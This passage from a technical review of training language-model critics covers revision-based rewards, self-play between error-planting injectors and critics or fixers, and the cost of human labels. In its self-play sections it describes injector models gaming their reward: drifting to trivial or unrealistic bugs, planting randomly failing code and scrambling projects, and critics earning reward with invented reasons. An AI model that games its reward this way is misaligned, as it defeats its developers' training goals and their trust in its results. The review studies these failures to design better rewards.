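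Unlike Tang and colleagues' version, this one barely penalizes a false alarm that the answering model ignores. When a correct answer stays correct after revision, the critic earns 0.8 for accepting it and 0.7 for wrongly rejecting it. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that the added reward improved both verdicts and problem-solving, since they trained one model to do both. To save computation, they used only one revision per critique, so their experiments don't test whether averaging over several helps.

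### Corrections without a test

Summaries and advice can't be checked with a test, but another model can compare a revision with the original. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have the answering model write five revisions for each critique. A judge model compares each revision with the first answer in both orders, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. The critique's reward is the average score, where a preferred revision counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

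They trained five critics this way on conversation, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. GPT-4 then compared new revisions with the original answers. The average score was 70.7% with the untrained critics and 81.0% with the trained ones. The more obvious method, training the critics on a judge's direct preferences between critiques, gave 73.3%.

These figures need a baseline, because a judge may rate almost any second draft above the first. When the answering models revised their work without a separate critic, the score was 72.6%, so the untrained critics added nothing on average and the trained ones added about eight points. The test also uses nearly the same measure as the reward, with a different judge. If both judges favor polished but incorrect revisions, the test would not reveal it.

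In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present *MultiCritique*, a method for producing training data that uses revisions to check GPT-4's grades of critiques. They collected critiques from four models, had GPT-4 grade the seriousness of the mistakes in each one, and paired critiques with clearly different grades. Four smaller models then each revised the answer eight times, giving 32 revisions per critique. The researchers kept a pair only if the critique with the better grade also led to better revisions on average. A reward model scored the revisions, except in mathematics, where the researchers compared the final answers with known results.

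They used the remaining 19,700 pairs to train a reward model for critiques, and trained the critic against it with PPO. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4's rating of the critiques rose from 5.71 before this stage to 6.07 after it. With GPT-4's grades alone and no check on revisions, the rating fell to 4.84, so checking revisions was a useful way to remove bad labels.

Reinforcement learning did not improve every kind of correction. GPT-4's ratings of revisions based on the critiques rose from 5.78 to 6.33. But in mathematics and programming, where the pass rate doesn't depend on a rater's preferences, 19.33% of revisions succeeded before the reinforcement learning and 19.26% after it.

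### Training the critic alongside an agent

So far the answering model has stayed fixed. If it also learns, its mistakes change, and advice that once helped may become useless. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore train the answering and critique models together. Their method, ECHO, is for agents that act over many steps, for example in a simulated online shop (WebShop) or science laboratory (SciWorld).

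The agent first attempts a task and receives a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. For each critique, the agent makes a new attempt with the critique added to the task, and receives a score $s_r$. GRPO then updates the agent according to its new scores, and the critic according to

$$r = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.1.$$

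The logarithm rewards improvements near a perfect score more. Going from 0.1 to 0.15 gives a reward of 0.05, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 gives 0.29. As with $R(y)$ in the improvement reward, the first score $s_o$ cancels when GRPO compares critiques of the same attempt, so the logarithm only adds emphasis to differences between high final scores. This can matter only in tasks with partial credit. On WebShop and SciWorld, both of which give partial credit, replacing the logarithm with the plain difference $s_r - s_o$ lowered the results by 2.0 to 4.3 points.

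Across four environments, an agent based on Qwen3-4B averaged 70.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 77.9 with ECHO, which took 11% to 25% longer to train. When Li and colleagues froze the critic and let only the agent learn, the average fell to 69.5, slightly worse than with no critic. The pattern was the same for a second base model, which averaged 74.1 without a critic, 79.0 with ECHO and 73.0 with a frozen critic.

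They conclude that a frozen critic goes stale. The agent's failures did change during training, which fits this explanation. But the critic started from the same base model as the agent, and the frozen version apparently never trained on these tasks. Training a critic on the tasks first and then freezing it would be a better test of staleness.

### Would a second attempt have worked anyway?

An answering model may fix its mistake after reading a useless critique, just because it tried again. During training, this mostly adds noise. If a second attempt succeeds 10% of the time regardless of what the critique says, every critique of that answer gets the same advantage, and comparing critiques within a group removes it.

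A rise in accuracy after critique can overstate what the critic contributed, because the model also gets a second attempt. In one of Xi and colleagues' experiments, a reasoning model answered university-level questions from TheoremQA. Its accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8% with a critic trained only by imitation. Yet that critic's verdicts were right just 24.4% of the time, about what it would have scored by calling every answer correct. Most of the gain probably came from trying again. Accuracy reached 30.4% with the two-stage critic, so the additional training added less than one percentage point here.

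Li and colleagues made the comparison directly. At three points in ECHO's training, they had the agent retry each task eight times with critiques and eight times without. The table shows the average change from the first attempt:

| Environment | Stage of training | Plain retry | Retry with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop | Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop | Late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
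| SciWorld | Early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld | Middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld | Late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

Retrying without a critique achieved almost nothing, so the critiques must have contained something useful. However, the critic had seen the official score and the scoring rules, and the agent that retried without a critique had not. Some of the benefit may come from the critiques passing on this information. Showing the agent its score without a critique would have separated this effect from that of the critic's own analysis.

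Li and colleagues also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check whether the new attempts fixed the problem that the critique had named. Excluding unclear cases, about 75% of attempts did so early in training and at least 90% did later. Xi and colleagues examined 600 critiques that had led to successful corrections. GPT-4o, given the reference solutions, judged that 96.2% of these critiques reached the right verdict and rated 93.3% as high quality. Successful corrections thus rarely followed a bad critique, at least with this critic, which had also been trained on verdicts. A separate problem is that a critique can succeed by giving the full solution.

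The opposite case, a good critique followed by a failed revision, is harder to handle. More revisions will reveal the critique's value if the answering model failed by bad luck. But if the model can't carry out the advice at all, the critique gets a reward of 0 every time, and the critic learns to write something else.

Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues tried different combinations of untrained critics and answering models, giving the critic the test results. Critiques from a 32-billion-parameter model raised the number of solved problems by 50% when a model of equal size revised the programs, but lowered it by 11% when a 7-billion-parameter model did. Judging by the percentages, each answering model had probably solved only about ten problems at first, so the difference is a few programs. Still, it shows that the reward for a critique can depend on which model revises the program.

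Lan and colleagues use several answering models, which makes the reward depend less on the abilities of any one of them. But the critic still gets no reward for pointing out a flaw that none of the models can repair, even if a person deciding whether to trust the answer would want to know about it.

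## What happens when the error planter and the critic train against each other?

A fixed collection of planted errors becomes too easy as the critic improves. OpenAI kept the bugs for CriticGPT difficult by updating the critic that its contractors had to fool, but did so only twice in several months. Self-play automates this by also training the injector, the model that plants the errors. When the injector plants a real error, the critic earns a reward for catching it, and the injector earns one if the critic misses it.

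Once the critic regularly catches the prefix bug in the file-access function, for example, planting it stops earning the injector reward, and training shifts the injector towards subtler edits, such as the switch from `realpath` to `abspath`. The errors get harder as the critic improves, without anyone having to write new ones. Unlike in debate, where a model defends its answer before a judge, nobody has to weigh arguments, because the critic's answer can be checked against the record of the edit. This check works only if the edit really introduced an error.

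### BugLab, an early contest over small bugs

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes a forerunner called BugLab, built for small bugs in Python. One model, the selector, chooses an edit from a fixed list: use a different variable, swap two arguments, change an operator or change a constant. The other, the detector, has to find and undo the edit or report that the code has no bug, but it doesn't write critiques.

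Let $s$ be a function from a collection of code $C$, $e$ an edit and $s_e$ the edited function. The detector's loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta(s_e, e)$ is high when it fails to find and undo the edit. With $\phi$ and $\theta$ as the weights of the selector $S$ and the detector, the objective is

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim C,\; e \sim S_\phi(s)}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(s_e, e)\big].$$

In practice, the two models take turns training. The selector makes five edited versions of a function, and the detector trains on these and the original. The selector then trains to choose whichever of the five edits gave the detector the highest loss.

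Training against the learned selector helped the detector with real bugs. A detector trained on randomly chosen edits located and repaired 21.2% of 2,374 bugs from real projects, compared with 24.2% for one trained against the selector. On randomly planted bugs, the two scored almost the same, 69.4% and 69.6%, so testing only on planted bugs would not have shown the benefit.

But the detector also became worse at recognising correct code. When tested on the same real functions after programmers had fixed them, the detector trained against the selector correctly reported no bug in 32.9% of them, compared with 47.5% for the one trained on random edits. When the researchers inspected 1,000 warnings from their best detector, 19 pointed to real bugs.

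Harmless edits are one likely cause. In Python, `x.find(y)` returns −1 if it finds nothing and a position of 0 or more otherwise, so `x.find(y) <= -1` and `x.find(y) == -1` mean the same thing. BugLab still counted swapping one for the other as planting a bug. A detector can't reliably spot such an edit because nothing is wrong with the code, so the selector does very well by choosing it.

The selector's mix of bug types also differed from that of real bugs. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the selector's bugs but 11.9% of real ones, while wrong comparison operators made up 7.4% of the selector's bugs and 17.1% of real ones. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the selector's bugs are hard to find but not necessarily realistic.

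### How Self-Play Critic works

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to written critiques of mathematical reasoning with a method called Self-Play Critic. The injector and the critic both start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before they compete, each model is trained to imitate examples based on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual solution steps as right or wrong.

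To make training examples for the injector, the researchers took pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. For each pair, GPT-4 chose one of five error types, such as a calculation error or a misread condition, and described how to turn the right step into the wrong one. This gave 13,000 examples. For the critic, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote long critiques of single steps, and GPT-4o shortened them. The researchers kept about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels.

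The contest then runs as follows:

1. An ordinary model, the solver, works through a problem, and the researchers pick a random step from a correct solution.
2. The injector rewrites this step to contain an error.
3. The solver continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The edit is valid if at least 75% of the continuations from the original reach the right answer and none from the altered step do.
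4. If the edit is valid, the critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the altered step, and writes a critique ending in a verdict.
5. If the verdict is "incorrect", the critic gets +1 and the injector −1. If the critic accepts the step, the rewards are reversed. An invalid edit also earns the injector −1.

The validity test removes most harmless edits without a human or a judge model. Suppose an edit passes only if all four of the solver's continuations fail. A rewording that leaves the solver with a 75% chance of success would then pass only 0.4% of the time. The test also discards many real errors that the solver often recovers from. An error with a 30% recovery rate would pass only 24% of the time. And because the test measures consequences, it could label a true statement as an error if that statement leads the solver into a dead end.

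The injector's training data contains equal numbers of valid edits that fooled the critic, valid edits that the critic caught, and invalid edits. The average reward is therefore −1/3. After subtracting this baseline, and before the KL penalty, an edit that fooled the critic has an advantage of 4/3, and a caught or invalid edit has an advantage of −2/3.

The injector's training needed the invalid edits. Before the injector and critic trained against each other, 21.5% of the injector's edits were valid when tested with one solver, and after two rounds, 33.6% were. When the researchers left the invalid edits out of the first round's training data, the share fell to 12.1%, apparently because training the injector only to fool the critic makes it less likely to plant errors that matter.

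The critic trains on a mixture of altered steps and correct ones, with equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. For each altered step, the researchers sampled four critiques and paired those that caught the error with those that missed it. With this pairing, the critic's accuracy after the first round was 76.8% on ProcessBench, a test of judging reasoning steps, compared with 75.0% without it. Like the groups in GRPO, the pairs compare critiques of the same step.

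However, this reward depends only on the critic's verdict, so the critic can still earn it with an invented reason, even though the injector recorded what it changed. BugLab was stricter because its detector had to locate the edit and undo it.

### What the critic learned from the contest

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three human-labelled sets of steps, with equal numbers of right and wrong steps. The errors were natural, so the results also measure how well the critic's training on planted errors transfers. One set, DeltaBench, contains long solutions by reasoning models, which the contest did not include.

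| Measure | After imitation | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| PRM800K, right steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps rejected | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| DeltaBench, right steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
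| DeltaBench, wrong steps rejected | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |

The final critic did better than the reasoning model whose critiques it had first imitated, which scored 75.2% on ProcessBench and 71.4% on PRM800K. On DeltaBench, however, the critic caught fewer wrong steps after training against the error planter than before. Its score there rose only because it accepted more correct steps, which also accounted for most of its gain on PRM800K. The correct steps in the training mixture may therefore have mattered as much as the planted errors.

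It is also unclear how much the injector's learning contributed. In the first round's matches, both models had only been trained to imitate examples, so the injector had not yet learned from the contest. That round produced 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained on ProcessBench. The second round, which used an injector trained on the contest, added 0.9 points there and 3.0 on PRM800K, but it also roughly doubled the training data. A fair test would give the critic the same amount of new data from the first-round injector.

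Whenever the critic rejected a step in a solution, the solver wrote a new one, up to five times. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 47.0% to 54.5%. A majority vote over five solutions alone did slightly better at 55.6%, and combining the vote with the critic reached 62.8%.

### Keeping the contest even

After the first round, the critic had pulled ahead of the injector. The new injector fooled the new critic with only 13.2% of its valid errors, compared with 32.5% for the old critic. When Chen and colleagues trained a critic on matches between the two new models and the first-round data, its ProcessBench accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then paired the new injector with the old critic and trained the old critic on the data from both rounds, which produced the final accuracy of 77.7%.

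They compare this to chess players, who learn most from opponents of similar strength. This may partly be because an uneven match gives fewer groups of critiques with both right and wrong verdicts to compare. If all errors were equally hard, a critic that misses 13.2% of them would produce both kinds of verdict in 43% of groups of four critiques, while one that misses 32.5% would do so in 78%. But having fewer mixed groups should only slow learning, so it doesn't explain why the critic got worse. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible with a few thousand examples.

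*Seirênes* (2026) describes a related instability, "one-sided dominance collapse", in a setup where an adversary writes misleading hints for a model that solves problems. If the problems are too easy for the solver, no hint misleads it, and training can penalise the adversary for failures it could not have avoided.

### When the opponent repairs the bug

In much of the work on code, the injector trains against a fixer, which repairs the bug, rather than a critic, which describes it. The fixer outputs a corrected program, and tests measure whether the fix worked. The injector's role is much the same as it is against a critic, and researchers have studied it more closely in the work on code.

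*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* uses one 32-billion-parameter model from Meta for both roles. The injector explores a software project, works out how to run its tests, plants a bug and weakens the tests that would reveal it. The fixer then makes eight attempts at a repair. If a share $s$ of them succeeds, the injector's reward is

$$
r = \begin{cases}
-1 & \text{if the bug fails the validity checks,}\\
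-\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\
1 - (1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$. One validity check restores each edited file separately and requires at least one failing test to pass again. This removes edits to files that have nothing to do with the bug.

The formula seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible to repair, but eight attempts can't distinguish these from impossible ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a valid bug has an expected reward of

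$$1 - (1+\alpha)\big[p + (1-p)^8\big].$$

The injector's expected reward is highest, at about 0.37, for bugs that the fixer repairs about a quarter of the time ($p$ near 0.26). At $p = 0.05$, all eight attempts fail about two thirds of the time and the expected reward is −0.28. At $p = 0.5$, the expected reward is 0.09.

This design made almost no difference in the experiments. The fixer was nearly as good when the researchers rewarded every valid bug equally, whatever its difficulty. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the injector too little information about what makes a bug hard.

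The injector's instructions mattered more. When the prompt just asked for bugs, the injector converged on trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and this produced the weakest fixer. Asking the injector to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and sometimes asking it to undo changes from the project's history instead worked best.

The full method raised the model's solve rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well than continuing to plant new ones. Planting new bugs may help because they suit the current model, or because the model benefits from the practice, since both roles share the same weights.

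### Drift towards bugs nobody would write

Choi and colleagues gave the injector more freedom. A single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, could make any edit to a correct program and then had to repair the result. A bug counted as valid if the program still ran but failed at least one test. The fixer made four attempts, and the injector's basic reward depended on the share $\rho$ that succeeded:

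$$
r_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}
-1 & \text{if the bug is invalid,}\\
1 & \text{if } 0.25 \le \rho \le 0.75,\\
-0.2 & \text{if } \rho = 0 \text{ or } \rho = 1,\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

With four attempts, the last case can't occur, so any bug that the fixer repairs one, two or three times earns the full reward. The probability of earning it is $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$, which peaks at 87.5% when $p = 0.5$. This reward therefore favours easier bugs than the reward in Self-play SWE-RL does.

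As intended, the injector's bugs became harder for a frozen fixer to repair, and the fixer became better at repairing bugs from a frozen injector. On bugs from other sources, however, the fixer's performance rose at first and later fell, most steeply on bugs that people had planted or edited. Tests can show that an edit breaks a program, but not whether a programmer or a model would plausibly make that mistake.

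To counter this drift, Choi and colleagues developed Anchored Self-Play, which uses 900 reference bugs drawn equally from the four sources in their earlier comparison. The fixer sometimes trains on a reference bug instead of a newly planted one. The injector's reward for a valid bug $b$ becomes

$$r = r_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{sim}(b) - B\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

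An embedding model turns the edit into a list of numbers that represents its content, and $\mathrm{sim}(b)$ is the edit's average similarity to the five closest reference edits, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $B$ is a running average of the injector's recent scores, so an edit gets a bonus only if it resembles the references more than the injector's recent bugs do on average. The bonus is at most 0.2, which is too small to give a bug that is too easy or too hard a higher reward than one of medium difficulty.

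The table shows the share of held-out bugs that each fixer repaired:

| Training | Planted by people | Model errors edited by people | Qwen's errors | gpt-oss-20b's errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Fixer trained, injector frozen | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

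Anchoring raised the average by 7.0 percentage points over ordinary self-play. The gain was about 11 points on the models' own errors and 3.4 points on the two kinds of error that involved people. With 127 programs per source, the 1.3-point gain on bugs planted by people amounts to fewer than two programs.

Neither part of the method did much alone. Mixing in reference bugs gave an average of 29.5%, and the similarity bonus gave 30.9%. Together, they helped even with only 50 reference bugs, which is encouraging for critic developers who have few natural errors.

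The test bugs came from the same four sources as the references, though, which gives anchoring an advantage. Anchoring helped far less on DebugBench, an outside collection, where the fixer repaired 60.3% of the bugs with anchoring, compared with 58.7% after ordinary self-play and 55.0% before training.

Despite the drift, ordinary self-play improves on the untrained model in the table for bugs planted by people. This is probably because the researchers used separate validation tasks to choose which saved version of each model to test, so they could avoid the later decline. In another comparison, ordinary self-play repaired only 31.7% of these bugs. With separate models for the two roles, the figure was 28.5%, so the drift seems to come from the reward rather than from sharing weights.

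Restricting the injector to a fixed set of edits, as BugLab did, didn't help either. It lowered the average to 23.4%, below the untrained model's.

### Rewarding bugs the fixer can learn from

Many of the bugs in such a contest give the fixer no training signal. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, examined 63 planted bugs, with four repair attempts on each. The fixer failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on three. GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same bug, so those 50 bugs (79.4%) contributed nothing to training. A stronger teacher model with fixed weights repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, so at least some of them were hard but not impossible.

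SWE-growth uses the teacher to sort the bugs. If the fixer always fails on a bug and the teacher repairs it at least half the time, the fixer learns to imitate the teacher's repairs. The fixer then tries the bugs again, and those it now repairs sometimes, but less often than the teacher, are used for reinforcement learning. The injector gets a reward of 1 if its bug is useful for either kind of training and 0 if the bug is valid but not useful. For most invalid edits, the reward is −0.4 or −1, depending on how badly they break the project.

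Starting from 101 real software issues, the method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. The researchers' own version of Self-play SWE-RL reached 29.1%, or 29.9% when the fixer could also imitate the teacher. The 29.9% result is the fairest comparison, and the method scored 1.8 points higher. The standard deviation between evaluation runs was more than one point.

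Training the injector made its bugs easier. The fixer repaired 24.0% of them in all four attempts, up from 8.7%, and the teacher did so for 60.0%, up from 39.1%. In an ordinary contest, this would mean the injector was losing. Here the result is mixed. A bug that the fixer always repairs is as uninformative as one it never repairs, but the teacher became more reliable on the bugs that the fixer repaired some of the time. It beat the fixer on all nine of these, compared with six of ten before the injector's training.

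### Why a pure contest need not lead to useful errors

Beating stronger opponents is the goal in chess, but for a critic, beating an injector is only practice for catching the errors that models make. A critic can get better at beating the injector without getting better at catching those errors, even if every planted error is real.

Suppose 90% of natural errors are of type A and 10% are of type B, and a critic of limited ability can be good at one type or moderate at both. One version catches 90% of A and 40% of B, and another catches 70% of each. The first catches 85% of natural errors and the second 70%. But an injector trained against the first would learn to plant only type B, and the critic would miss 60% of the planted errors. The contest therefore favours the second version, which is worse in actual use, because the rewards don't reflect how common each type is.

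An injector that can choose its own problems has even better strategies. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes two. The injector could add code that fails at random with a chosen probability, and scramble the whole project so that nobody can find that code. In the file-access function, the code might refuse one valid request in four. The injector would control the difficulty exactly, and the fixer could learn nothing from the bug.

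A more likely strategy is to find one kind of problem with adjustable difficulty. For example, an injector that sets multiplication problems could keep making the numbers longer as the solver improves. The problems would stay at the ideal difficulty, but the solver would practise only multiplication. These arguments are theoretical, and the paper notes that a model may never discover the first strategy. It still recommends basing the bugs on varied real code, keeping the injector close to its initial instructions, and stopping training before the injector finds its best strategy.

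Developers have added three kinds of terms to the injector's reward, and each prevents a different failure:

| Term | How developers measure it | Failure it prevents | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | A test fails, or the solver can no longer reach the answer | Harmless edits that count as errors | Real errors that are trivial or impossible to find |
| Difficulty | The opponent succeeds some of the time | Errors that are always or never caught | One narrow type of error, adjusted to the right difficulty |
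| Realism | The edit resembles known errors | Strange errors that no person or model would make | Gaps in the collection of known errors |

Self-Play Critic has a strong validity term, but only its starting examples and the KL penalty keep the planted errors realistic. It ran for only two rounds, which may be why Chen and colleagues report no drift like that in code repair. They didn't compare the planted errors with natural ones as training went on, so a longer run could well have the same problem.

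### What carries over from repair to critique

The fixers in these contests always receive a faulty program, so unlike a critic, they never have to decide whether anything is wrong. The results from BugLab and DeltaBench show that the ability to catch errors can improve during a contest while the ability to accept correct work gets worse, or the reverse, so a critic's developer has to measure both.

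The difficulty reward is also riskier when training critics, because a verdict is much easier to guess than a repair. A critic that misses the error and guesses at random is right half the time. Under the reward used by Choi and colleagues, such an error would earn the injector the full reward 87.5% of the time, the highest chance possible. This measure of difficulty would make sense only if the critic also had to identify the planted error, which could be checked against the injector's own description of its edit.

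*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether practice at repair improves critique. One model acts as both injector and solver. The injector replaces about a tenth of a correct solution with misleading reasoning, and the solver continues from there without warning. The solver earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right, and the injector earns 1 if that answer is wrong.

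The test used problems that Qwen3-8B solved four times out of four without interference. Training through the contest alone raised the model's accuracy from 14.7% to 44.4% when GPT-5 planted errors. Its ability to find the first wrong step in a given solution and explain it correctly improved less, from 18.2% to 26.9%. So most of what the model learned about recovering from errors did not carry over to finding and explaining them.

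Adding a form of imitation had a much larger effect. The model saw the original and altered passages side by side, wrote a short repair, and then trained to produce that repair from the altered passage alone. This raised recovery to 98.7% and correct explanations to 95.1%. The original passage, like the test results in CTRL, was help that the model had at first but later had to work without.

Those scores are for problems the model could already solve, where it can compare each step with its own reasoning. When Li and colleagues gave the model its own wrong answers, it corrected only 10.7% of them after the full training, compared with 4.2% before.

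## How much human labelling does a critic still need?

Several methods for training critics are said to need no human supervision, which usually means only that nobody wrote or rated critiques. With self-play, developers don't have to pay people to plant errors, but they still need tests and known answers that people had to produce.

### What human critiques cost

The CriticGPT study gives some of the few public figures on human labelling. Contractors reviewing ChatGPT's code from scratch took a median of about fifty minutes per critique. At that rate, a thousand critiques would take more than 800 hours.

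CriticGPT's training set contains about 19 million tokens: 12.0 million in model critiques, 4.7 million in answers, 1.3 million in questions and 0.9 million in human critiques. Dividing token counts by average lengths gives about 7,300 human critiques, one for each answer in that part of the data. Those answers also have three model critiques each, as in the tampering protocol, so the human critiques are probably the contractors' descriptions of the bugs they inserted.

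Human critiques therefore make up only about 5% of the text, but the contractors also had to insert the bugs and compare critiques of roughly 13,000 answers. Collecting the data took several months. McAleese and colleagues don't report how long it took to insert a bug or compare four critiques, or what the contractors earned, so the cost is unknown.

Among other human datasets, those with more detailed labels are smaller. PRM800K has about 800,000 labels, but each is only a rating of one step in a mathematical solution, with no explanation of what is wrong. Kong and colleagues used only about 2,000 annotations of proofs, but these were full annotations by experts. The experts who rated critiques of conceptual arguments spent at least 5 minutes on each, so rating all 951 once would take one person at least about 80 hours.

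Chen and colleagues point out that labels also go out of date when new models replace the ones whose mistakes people labelled. A human critique applies to a single answer, whereas a test suite or a known answer can label every new attempt at the same problem. Most of the savings in critic training come from this reuse.

### What people still supply

The table lists the human work behind five methods that avoid some or all human labelling of critiques:

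| Method | What people supply | What models supply |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, by Xie and colleagues | 18,820 programming problems with tests | Starting critiques, written with the test results in view |
| Critique-RL, by Xi and colleagues | Mathematics problems with known answers, from three existing collections | 6,000 starting critiques |
| Self-Play Critic, by Chen and colleagues | Step labels from PRM800K, and problems with known answers | Starting critiques and examples of how to plant errors |
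| Anchored Self-Play, by Choi and colleagues | Tests and correct programs for 900 tasks, and about 450 bugs that people planted or edited | About 450 failed attempts at the tasks |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, by Shao and colleagues | 17,503 contest problems, expert scores for proofs and expert ratings of critiques | Labels for new proofs in the last two rounds |

Xie and colleagues describe CTRL as working "without human supervision", which is true of its critiques but not of its tests. Chen and colleagues write that their method removes the need to label steps by hand. This is true during the contest, but the injector and the critic both learned from hand-labelled steps beforehand. Xi and colleagues accurately claim only to avoid a stronger supervisor.

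Existing tests and answers take little effort to reuse, but they need cleaning. Xie and colleagues started with 26,443 problems and discarded more than a quarter, partly because of malformed tests.

Anchored Self-Play trains a model to repair code rather than criticise it, but its experiments measure how much human-made bugs help. Ordinary self-play repaired 29.1% of the test bugs. Adding a reference pool of model errors alone raised this to 32.0%, a pool of human bugs alone to 34.4%, and a mixed pool to 36.1%. A developer with tests but no annotators could therefore expect slightly less than half of the mixed pool's gain.

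Evaluation takes human work too. The 81 validation tasks that helped Choi and colleagues avoid versions that had drifted also included human-made bugs.

### SCRIT: critiques written with a correct solution in view

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, present SCRIT, a method in which a model produces its own training critiques. It needs neither human critiques nor a stronger model, and works as follows:

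1. Seven models each write a solution to 452,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers keep problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. This leaves 665,000 solutions, half of them wrong.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads one of these solutions next to a different solution that reached the right answer. It notes the key ideas and likely pitfalls, checks the steps until it finds an error, and gives a verdict. It then writes a correction that keeps everything before the error.
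3. The same model judges the correction, this time without the reference solution. The critique stays in the dataset only if the model finds no error in the correction.
4. The model trains to imitate the remaining critiques with the reference solution hidden, so the finished critic can work without one.

The reference solution prevents what Tang and colleagues call rubber-stamping, where the model approves a wrong solution because it doesn't understand the problem well enough to reject it. But the reference solution also makes a new shortcut possible.

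Suppose a car travels somewhere at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h, and a solution gives its average speed as 50 km/h. The reference solution divides the total distance by the total time and gets 48. A good critique explains that the slower leg takes longer and so counts for more in the average, while a shallow one approves every step but the last and rejects that one only because 50 isn't 48.

Comparing only final answers would accept both critiques, because the model has seen the answer, 48, and can copy it. Judging the whole correction might reject the critique whose correction jumps to 48 without explanation.

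About half of the critiques (51.4%) passed the check. The pass rate was 91.8% for school-level word problems but only 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the check removes most of the olympiad data, where a critic is most likely to need practice. The final training set had 170,000 examples, split equally between right and wrong solutions.

After training, the model corrected 50.0% of wrong solutions, up from 39.7%. When it reviewed its own solutions, the share of correct answers rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. On tests that also required it to find the first wrong step, its average F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0, though its F1 on PRM800K rose only from 23.7 to 24.6.

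Smaller runs with 10,000 examples separate the effects of the reference solution and the check. Average correction accuracy was 53.0% before training, 56.0% after training on unchecked critiques and 56.8% after training on checked ones, so the reference solution accounted for most of the gain. The check mattered more for finding the first wrong step, where F1 was 37.8 before training, 37.2 without the check and 40.2 with it.

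Tang and colleagues also compared SCRIT with a version in which the model planted an error in a correct solution, then criticised and corrected it. With all the data, this version's correction accuracy fell to 49.0%, worse than before training, while SCRIT reached 58.3%. The planted errors were repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. This suggests that when known answers are available, a model may learn more from natural errors and a correct solution than from errors it plants itself.

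### DeepSeekMath-V2: labels from many analyses

SCRIT needs known answers to start, and a proof has no final answer to compare. Shao and colleagues first had experts score proofs and rate critiques. As the proofs became harder and their errors subtler, scoring took longer, so the researchers began showing the experts several of the critic's analyses of each proof. The experts could then check the reported flaws instead of searching for them.

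The meta-verifier, which judges whether reported flaws are real, could do much of this checking as well. The automatic procedure therefore has these steps:

1. The critic writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes $m$ separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
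3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a problem that survives the checks, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

For example, the faulty proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even uses the same $k$ (unrelated to the threshold in step 3) for both numbers. Suppose three of eight analyses score the proof 0 for this reason, one scores it 0 because it supposedly leaves out negative numbers, and four find nothing wrong. The meta-verifier should confirm the first three and reject the complaint about negative numbers. With a threshold of two, the proof gets the label 0, even though five of the eight analyses missed the error.

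The threshold protects sound proofs from invented flaws. If each analysis independently reports a flaw that survives the checks with probability $f$, and all of these analyses give the same lowest score, the chance of reaching the threshold is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} f^j (1-f)^{n-j}.$$

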